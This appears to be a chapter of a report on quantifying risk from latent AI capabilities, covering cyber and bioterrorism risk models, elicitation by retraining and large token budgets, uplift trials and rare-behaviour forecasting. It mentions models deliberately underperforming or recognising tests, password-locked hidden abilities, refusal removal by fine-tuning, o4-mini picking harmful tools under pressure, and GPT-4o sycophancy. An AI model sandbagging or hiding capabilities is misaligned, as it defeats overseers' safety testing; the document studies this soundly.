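The example above allows for only one attempt at a time. A popular model has millions of users, and if it has a dangerous capability, all of them have access to it. Their attempts are correlated because they all depend on whether the model has that capability.

Suppose 50 people make an attempt in one year, and there is again a 20% chance that the model has the capability. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success if the model has the capability and no chance otherwise. An assessor who ignored the attempts' shared dependence on the capability would treat them as independent, each with a 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%, chance of success. The table compares that calculation with the correct one.

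| Successful attacks in the year | If attempts were independent | If all depend on one model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18% | 13% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Three or more | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The average is 0.2 successful attacks in both columns, but the successes cluster when everybody uses the same model. There is then an 87% chance that every attempt fails, but a year with three or more successful attacks is about fourteen times as likely as it would be if the attempts were independent. Several epidemics or blackouts at once would be much harder to handle than the same number spread over decades. The first success would also be strong evidence that others could follow.

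A trick for bypassing a model's safeguards can connect attempts in the same way, because thousands of people can copy what one person discovers. This connection also helps defenders if the developer runs the model on its own computers, since a single fix can then stop all the attempts. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot do this.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues replace the chance of misuse with two quantities, the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They then estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. Multiplying the four quantities gives the expected harm per year. Most of the team, like most of Touzet's co-authors, work at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk.

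The first step is to choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattack, one set of categories produced 560 combinations. The assessor keeps those that are common or plausible and in which AI could make a difference. The second step is to break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. Smaller parts are easier to think about and show where defenders could intervene. But if the parts are too small, each expert may imagine a different attack, and the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

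The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk without AI, from past incidents and specialists' judgement. To check the specialists, SaferAI secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, which suggests that he was reading carefully and had firm views, though this tested only one person.

Fourth, the assessor chooses measurements of the AI model relevant to each part of the scenario. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date.

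The fifth step, which relies most on opinion, connects those measurements to the real world. The assessor asks experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one a model can do, and then to estimate, for example, how likely it is that a criminal gang with full access to that model could write a particular kind of malware. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

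In the last step, a computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than a billion dollars of damage this year." A regulator could compare such a statement with a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability and size of harm.

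The calculation uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect events that influence one another. It can represent shared causes, which ordinary trees handle badly. For example, suppose an attack has ten stages and attackers complete each stage 80% of the time on average. If the stages were independent, 11% of attacks would succeed (0.8<sup>10</sup>). Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and complete each stage 95% of the time, while the other half complete each stage 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but 31% of attacks now succeed, nearly all of them by the skilled half. A network can represent this by making skill a common cause of all ten stages.

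### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states and include sabotage of infrastructure. It measures harm only in dollars, although attacks on infrastructure can also kill people.

The researchers divided the attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. They measured AI models with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

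Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's AI model, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The team compared a world without AI to two levels of AI capability. The lower level represented the best models of October 2025, which could do about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The higher level was a model that could do all the tasks in both benchmarks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the higher level is probably now the better guide.

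At the lower level, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, where the AI estimators thought models already helped attackers research their victims and write personalised emails. The estimates rose further at the higher level.

Expected harm fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimators argued that current tools could slow or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall is probably an artefact of the shape of the estimates. Some baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The AI estimators often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even when they expected AI to make little difference.

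Human experts and AI estimators both assessed the scenario with small businesses. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI estimators'. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the AI estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Two gaps of that size, multiplied together, are enough to make the total eleven times lower. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low as well.

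Neither group was fully consistent. The AI estimators sometimes gave a lower risk for a model that could do harder tasks, even though, under the question's assumptions, it could also do all the easier ones. One human expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

Murray and colleagues name three stages of an attack that gained most from AI: getting into the network, running malicious code there, and doing the final damage, such as encrypting a company's files. Their detailed results also include moving from one computer to another and gaining wider permissions. The pattern varied a lot between scenarios. Getting in was one of the most important stages in many scenarios but made a negative contribution in others. The extra harm came from more attackers in some scenarios and from a higher success rate or more damage per attack in others.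 A developer that tested for only one hacking skill could therefore miss much of the change in risk.

Sabotage of large infrastructure looked more like a danger that depends on one capability. The AI estimators' estimates were that current models could help little with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to do every benchmark task could probably help. An assessor would expect this difference if the lack of one ability were holding attackers back. However, the estimates are an AI model's opinion, and nobody has measured the difference.

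The estimates assume that attackers can bypass all of a model's safeguards and that defenders do not improve in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons within and between scenarios more useful.

### From biological test results to expected deaths

Several AI companies test whether their models can help people with biological work that terrorists might misuse. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, asks how many deaths to expect if a test shows that a model can provide such help. He considers only one threat model, in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person.

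For each of three groups of people, his model multiplies six quantities: the size of the group, the share with the necessary laboratory skills, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. About 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million have degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and another 200 million have neither. He assumes that 20% of the biologists, 1% of the graduates and 0.1% of the others have the laboratory skills today.

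Hardly any of them want to cause an epidemic. Righetti guesses that about 0.3 in a million of the biologists would try each year, and fewer in the other groups. He puts the chance of an epidemic at 20% if somebody releases a virus, and the average death toll at 2.5 million.

Righetti then supposes that a controlled trial has found that an AI model raises the graduates' success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 11%, and that national security experts have judged attack plans made with the model's help to be satisfactory. From these imagined results, he infers that the biologists' success rate would double to 40%, because a model that helps graduates this much would probably help specialists too. He also infers that the graduates and the others would be twice as likely to try, because they would know that the model would help them. A second scenario adds AI help in discovering more dangerous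 viruses. All the figures exclude the effect of any new safeguards.

The table shows his central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets, and the medians from six specialists who reviewed his work.

| | Without AI help | AI help with laboratory work and planning | AI help with virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
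| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Specialists: yearly chance | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Specialists: expected deaths | 5,000 | 7,000 | 68,000 |

In the first AI scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because the people who gain the ability are less likely to use it than the biologists who already had it. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a standard American figure of $8.75 million per life.

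The estimates are very sensitive to combined changes in the inputs. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of graduates who would try rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial of a model can measure the success rate, but not how many people would try because of that model.

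Righetti's central estimates of deaths appear to be the medians of his simulations. The averages are higher because of the small chance of an enormous epidemic. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, a common assumption for quantities that span several factors of ten, his baseline range implies an average of about 8,000 deaths a year instead of 2,000. An assessor comparing this danger with others should use the average, since that is what "expected deaths" normally means.

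Righetti reports that the specialists, and five forecasters with strong records who also took part, gave medians similar to his own. For the first AI scenario, though, the specialists differ from him on how much AI adds to the risk, which is what matters most to a developer. His expected deaths increase sevenfold, whereas theirs increase by only 40%. The ranges are so wide that this difference could be an accident of a small sample. All the reviewers had also read a draft with his numbers and reasons, which makes their agreement with him weaker support for his estimates.

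### How far to trust the numbers

Critics can fairly say that most of these inputs are guesses. Righetti considers his evidence weakest on how many people would try and whether a virus would spread. Both groups of reviewers were sharply divided on whether it would spread. He also withholds part of his reasoning because publishing it could help an attacker, so most readers cannot check it.

Nobody has yet caused an epidemic through terrorism, but that record limits the risk only loosely. If 50 comparable years had passed without such an epidemic, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 6% a year. That is forty times Righetti's baseline and nearly six times his estimate for the first AI scenario, so the record is compatible with both.

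The argument for publishing uncertain estimates is that a developer who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision relies on the same guesses without letting anyone examine them. If the numbers are written down, critics can change the ones they doubt. For example, somebody who shares Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that practical obstacles defeat most weapons programmes could lower the laboratory success rates and see how much risk remains. This is a reason to make the estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. A result that holds up under large changes to the doubtful inputs deserves much more weight than one that depends on a single guess.

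A model also leaves out any route to disaster that its builders did not imagine. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term to allow for causes missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that are already common. They think this is acceptable for forecasts of about a year, since new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the total over that time.

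That reasoning is less comforting for a latent capability, whose main danger may be an attack that nobody could carry out before. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of such attacks is zero, so multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The assessor has to estimate the new rate directly, without past cases to start from. Very large losses are also hard to estimate. The SaferAI method relies on experts' estimates of averages, and its developers expect it to understate total harm when rare disasters account for much of it. They recommend modelling those disasters separately.

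SaferAI does not claim that its method fits diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. The method needs an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, has no such sequence, so a low total from a set of attack scenarios does not measure that risk. Wisakanto and colleagues try to include gradual and systemic harms by listing ways small effects can accumulate or spread. They describe this as choosing breadth over depth, and rely on structured judgement for most of the social steps.

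Testing the estimates against events is harder still, though it is possible for some of SaferAI's predictions. One of its models predicts a substantial increase in certain ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens. But AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to tell what caused an increase. SaferAI also hopes to publish predictions about trials of people working with AI before the results are known. Accurate predictions about ransomware would give some reason to trust the method, but they would not show that an estimate for a one-in-a-thousand-year epidemic was right.

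Developers have no settled method to copy. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and report no consensus on what the state of the art is, although the European code tells developers to use it. They leave open how to structure a risk model, how many scenarios to cover, how to combine evidence, how to validate the result and who should be responsible for it. This list of open questions is more credible because the co-authors include Wisakanto, Murray and several of Murray's colleagues at SaferAI, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own methods. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluators to check risk models, and want institutions to keep the models up to date.

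For a latent capability, the most important error may be in the benchmark scores, before experts estimate anything. SaferAI's calculations assume these scores are accurate. If testers failed to draw out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately performed badly, every scenario that uses the scores will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other parameter if they added it to their network.

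## Testing for a capability nobody has seen

*Elicitation* means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to draw out the most a model can do. Testing well for a latent capability mostly means trying what a determined attacker would try, before any attacker does.

### Choosing the tasks

The tester starts with the threat model and picks out the steps that people currently find hard, because an AI model helps attackers most where they would otherwise fail. In an attack on a power grid, the hard step is taking over the industrial control systems. A high score for writing phishing emails would be weak evidence that a model can do this.

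The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built two simulated networks for tests of this kind. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An agent has to chain the steps together, which matters because a model can do well on each skill separately and still fail to combine them.

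Tests of dangerous biological capabilities have to use harmless stand-ins, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a dangerous virus and then check whether the virus works. For one test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked biologists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures they had used that weren't available online. The biologists then introduced a mistake and described what would happen, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. A model can't answer such questions by remembering a web page. But the questions concern ordinary research, so answering them doesn't by itself show that the model would help somebody make a weapon.

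### Refusals, tools and computing time

A model that refuses to answer scores zero, even if it could answer correctly. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model published in August 2025, scored zero for this reason on a set of questions about creating biological threats. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then trained a version that no longer refused and had extra training in biology, and it scored above the experts' level of about 20%. Testers should therefore use a version that complies with every request. Outsiders who can't get one have to look for ways around the refusals, as an attacker would.

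The model also needs the tools an attacker would give it, such as a web browser and a command line, and enough computing time to use them. Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent may use, and everything it reads or writes counts towards the limit. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing a task fails, even if it would have finished with a higher limit.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much these limits matter. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit more than one answer. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 12 percentage points to the average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, rose about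 as much between 1 million and 10 million tokens, though the sample had only 12 problems. Scores rose by about one point or less on two software benchmarks that testers already ran with large budgets, and almost not at all on a set of hard medical questions.

Hacking is the clearest case for testing with large budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. This is expensive for testers because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. An attacker with one target may need to pay for only a few runs, so a test with a small budget can miss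 attacks that a criminal could easily afford.

Tests with small token budgets are also most likely to miss a model's ability to do the longest tasks, and a catastrophic attack is likely to involve long ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needed thousands of tokens for tasks a person could finish in a minute and millions for hour-long tasks. One of the simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

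AISI also estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Measured progress over the past year was also about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra computing. So a developer that tests every new model with the same small budget may underestimate each one by more than the last.

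Testers can sensibly stop raising the token budget once the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested was still improving at 100 million. When testers can't reach that point, they should publish the score at each budget so that readers can see it was still rising.

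How much help the model should get during the test depends on the threat model. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they did not. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see immediately whether they have gained access. A novice trying to grow a virus may wait days to learn that something went wrong, and may never learn what it was. A score that relies on instant feedback is therefore realistic for the hacker but probably too high for the novice.

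### Retraining the model

If an attacker could retrain the model, the tester should retrain it first. This applies to any open-weight model, and to closed models whose weights somebody might steal. It is often unclear whether retraining revealed an ability or taught it, but this hardly matters for a safety test, because an attacker who did the same training would get the same model.

In 2024 it was still unclear how well retraining could uncover an ability that prompts did not. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because they had hidden the ability themselves, they knew it was there and could measure how much of it came back when they retrained the model without the password.

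On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden capability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But when the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below its hidden level, however many examples the model trained on.

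Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers without showing it any. This usually worked if the locked model was already right some of the time. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were almost no correct answers to reward.

These results are encouraging for abilities that people also have, because a specialist can write the worked examples. Nobody could write them for an ability that exceeds any person's, so the results are less encouraging there. The hiding was also artificial, and an ability that arises by accident may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, unlocking the ability took two to four times as much data when models had learned to hide it from the start of their training.

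OpenAI applied the idea to gpt-oss before publishing the model. Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker with expertise in machine learning, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on those requests fell close to zero.

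To improve the model's biology skills, researchers gave it a web browser and trained it on specialised questions and on laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. Its scores rose substantially. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well on average as OpenAI's o3. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

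In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking challenges made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. The failures mostly reflected general weaknesses that hacking practice did little to fix, such as poor use of time and giving up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. Somebody searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

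OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached OpenAI's "High" level in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. That conclusion contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in that answer, but the experiment was a serious attempt to prove the model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what was already available. They did not retrain the other models, so gpt-oss probably added even less than the comparison suggests. They warn that a series of releases could together create a serious danger even if each one adds little.

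### Comparing people with and without the model

None of these tests involves the person who would misuse the model. To measure uplift directly, a researcher randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares how well the two groups do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody told the participants which procedures or materials to use.

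Of the 77 people with the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling more often than not.

The models may have helped with the earlier stages. A larger share of the group with the models got as far as each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. For example, 69% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less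 weight than the comparison they had planned.

Participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks but helped participants less than those results would suggest, which is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift.

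Righetti, who helped lead the trial, had imagined a much larger effect in his bioterrorism model, where AI raised graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. The trial is evidence against mid-2025 AI models causing an elevenfold increase, though its participants and tasks differed from those in his model. It is weak evidence about today's AI models, which are far more capable.

In a cheaper design, participants work only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study with 10 novices from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with a scientific or technical background and programming experience. Such studies can keep up with new models more easily, but they can't show whether a participant can keep cells alive.

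### What a negative result is worth

The last step is to state what the testers did not try, so that critics can judge which omissions might change the answer. Wallace and colleagues are unusually frank about what they left out. Their training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and did not build a system in which several agents divide the work. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

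A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may not have found the right prompt, tool or training, and a better method could later raise the score. The model may also recognise that it is being tested or perform below its ability, which makes a negative result even weaker evidence.

This is a lower bound on ability, but the danger could be smaller than the test results imply. A simulated network is usually easier to attack than a real one, and the novices in the laboratory trial gained less from the models than the benchmarks had suggested.

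A negative result is still evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its weight. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The test catches 70% of real cases and never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability. The test would catch 140 of them and miss 60. It would also correctly clear the 800 models without the capability, so 860 models would pass in all. The chance that a model has the capability even though it passed is therefore

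0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 60/860, or about 7%.

In the earlier biological weapon example, the same 20% chance led to 200 expected deaths a year. Passing this test would reduce that to about 70. If the test caught only 30% of real cases, the chance remaining after a pass would be 15%, and if it caught 95%, about 1%.

The catch rate is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many capabilities testers have missed. One way is to use password-locked models. A developer could hide a known ability in ten models, give them to a testing team without the password, and count how many times the team finds it. If the team found it in seven, the best estimate would be 70%, although with only ten models the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The estimate would probably be too high for abilities that nobody had planted.

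### From hundreds of queries to millions

A test may include a few hundred or a few thousand questions, but the model will later answer millions. If none of 900 attempts to get dangerous instructions succeeds, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at one in 300. At that rate, 90,000 attempts would produce about 300 successes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from the same 900 attempts. A model's answers vary, so a question it refuses on one try might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each question, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. Most of the risk comes from a few questions with unusually high probabilities, and the highest probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of questions grows.

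Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, the method assumes that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>,

where *C* and *k* are constants that the tester estimates from the ten riskiest questions in the sample. Every tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies the logarithm by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. These are 10<sup>−3</sup> and 10<sup>−2</sup>, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest question in 10,000 would get a harmful answer about 5% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. The small test might have produced no harmful answers at all.

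Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across a wider set of test sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the worse error because they give a developer false confidence.

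A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the alternative is often to assume that what didn't happen in the test won't happen later. The larger weakness is that the method assumes future questions will resemble the test questions. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and share the approaches that work. The forecasts also only estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, so they can't reveal an ability that appears only with better tools or after retraining.

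### Whether tests can rule out a capability

Researchers and officials from 13 countries, including people from the leading AI companies, met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

This is correct if ruling something out means reducing its probability to nearly zero. The 7% in the example is far from zero, and it depends on a catch rate that nobody has measured. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the remaining risk is small enough, and can sometimes learn that from several weak tests.

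Failure at an easy task can be evidence that a model lacks the skills for a harder one. Wallace and colleagues accept that success on their simulated networks would not have shown that gpt-oss could carry out a serious attack. But they regard failure as strong evidence that it lacked skills it would need, because the simulations were simpler than real companies' networks.

The other reason is that one test can catch what another misses. Jones and colleagues point out that forecasting and retraining rely on different assumptions, and suggest that weighing them against each other could lead to better decisions. Combining tests helps less when they miss the same cases. The table continues the example with tests that each catch 70% of real cases. In the last column, all the tests miss the same one in five real cases, perhaps because the testers all use the same tools.

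| Tests passed | Chance of the capability if the tests miss independently | Chance if one real case in five escapes them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 7% | 7% |
| Two | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Three | 0.7% | 4.8% |

The third result lowers the expected deaths in the earlier example to about 7 a year if the tests are independent, but the figure stays near 48 if they share a blind spot. In that case, no number of further tests of the same kind would lower it much. A second benchmark from the same team may therefore add very little. A laboratory trial, a retrained version of the model or an outside team with its own methods would probably add more.

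When testers can't tell whether a model has a capability, they can assume it does and examine the model's propensity to use it. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated dangerous tools and a safe way of doing the same job, then made the safe way fail and put the models under pressure, for example from a deadline. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 16% on their measure of harmful choices when the dangerous tool had an alarming name, and 59% when the tool had a harmless name but kept the warnings about its effects. Such results help testers assess whether an agent might cause harm unprompted, but not the risk of deliberate misuse.

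### A danger on nobody's list

All of this requires somebody to have named the capability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 AI companies from 0 to 100% on their commitment to search for new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Companies may do more than they promise. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in 2022. But outsiders can't rely on a search that a company's policy doesn't mention.

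OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for adding a risk to their lists, and both require that the risk be measurable. This is a reasonable way to decide what to track, but it makes unfamiliar dangers harder to add, because nobody can measure a capability that hasn't been described yet.

Passing tests for known dangers is almost no evidence against a danger the tests don't cover. If the tests had a 5% chance of exposing such a capability by accident, and the prior probability that the system had it was 20%, passing would lower that probability only to 19%.

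Testers can still search without a named target, for example by starting with what is new about the model. McFadyen and colleagues identified the tasks that each new model was the first to solve in at least two of five attempts. They did this to study progress, but a developer could show such a list to specialists in many fields and ask what a malicious person might do with each new ability. The specialists could also try Wisakanto and colleagues' exercise of imagining one ability at its highest plausible level. They would then need time with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and freedom to investigate anything that surprised them.

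Retraining a model on a varied set of exercises is a less promising shortcut for bringing out abilities nobody was looking for. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered little of what was hidden in other subjects when they trained on a subject that had not been locked, although examples from one locked subject often unlocked others.

A trial release to a limited number of users would bring in people with knowledge and purposes that the testers lack, but someone would still have to notice the danger. The forecasting method needs a rule for deciding which answers count as harmful, and no such rule exists for an unknown danger. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch that a version of GPT-4o was agreeing with users to an unhealthy degree, including some who were harming themselves. That was a familiar chatbot failing, which anyone could recognise from a transcript. A dangerous answer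 in an obscure branch of chemistry might look ordinary to everyone except a chemist.

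## Watching for change between tests

A test result describes one version of a model, with one set of tools, on the day of the test. Afterwards, the developer keeps training the model, users connect it to new tools, and somebody may find a better way to use it. A model can improve slowly at every part of a task and still become able to do the whole task rather suddenly, so the trend in past scores may not show an assessor even roughly when to start worrying.

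### How smooth progress produces an abrupt danger

Suppose that an attack takes 20 steps and that a failure at any step ends it. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the attack 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). The completion rate rises to 36% if the model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and to 82% if it succeeds 99% of the time.

| Success at each step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
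|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost never |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | almost never |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

As reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, the score on five-step tasks rises from 59% to 95%. A developer that tests only those tasks sees what looks like ordinary progress, while the 20-step attack has gone from usually failing to usually working.

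Steady progress can also look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model fails at 40% of steps today, and developers halve that failure rate every six months. In six months, the 20-step attack works about 1% of the time. Eighteen months after that, with the failure rate still halving on the same schedule, it works 60% of the time.

Real steps are not independent, and a good agent can notice a mistake and try again. If a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time gets one more try after a failure, both tries fail only 1% of the time, so its reliability per step rises to 99%. A single new skill, such as checking its own work, or a tool that reports errors could therefore raise its chance of completing the 20-step attack from 12% to 82%. But some steps allow no second try because a failure alerts the defenders, and sometimes one step is so much harder than the rest that the attack's success depends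 almost entirely on it.

Testers can get some warning by making many attempts. At 80% reliability per step, ten attempts at the 20-step attack have an 11% chance of at least one success, but 100 attempts have a 69% chance. On this arithmetic, one success in 100 is what testers would see at the start of a rapid rise in the success rate, though they could easily dismiss it as a fluke.

Much of this came up in a dispute over whether sudden jumps in ability are real. In 2022, researchers, many of them at Google, collected examples of these jumps, which they called "emergent abilities". The next year, a Stanford team attributed many of them to the scoring method. If an answer has ten digits and only a perfect answer counts, the score is roughly the accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power, so steady improvement per digit looks like a sudden jump. When the team gave partial credit, many of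 the jumps disappeared.

An assessor can use both partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores. Partial credit is better for forecasting because it shows a model's progress before it can complete the whole task. The all-or-nothing score is usually a better measure of the danger, since an attacker who needs to shut down a power station gains little from completing 19 of the 20 steps.

### Claude Mythos Preview

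On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not offer the model to the public. The company gave access to selected partners that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good.

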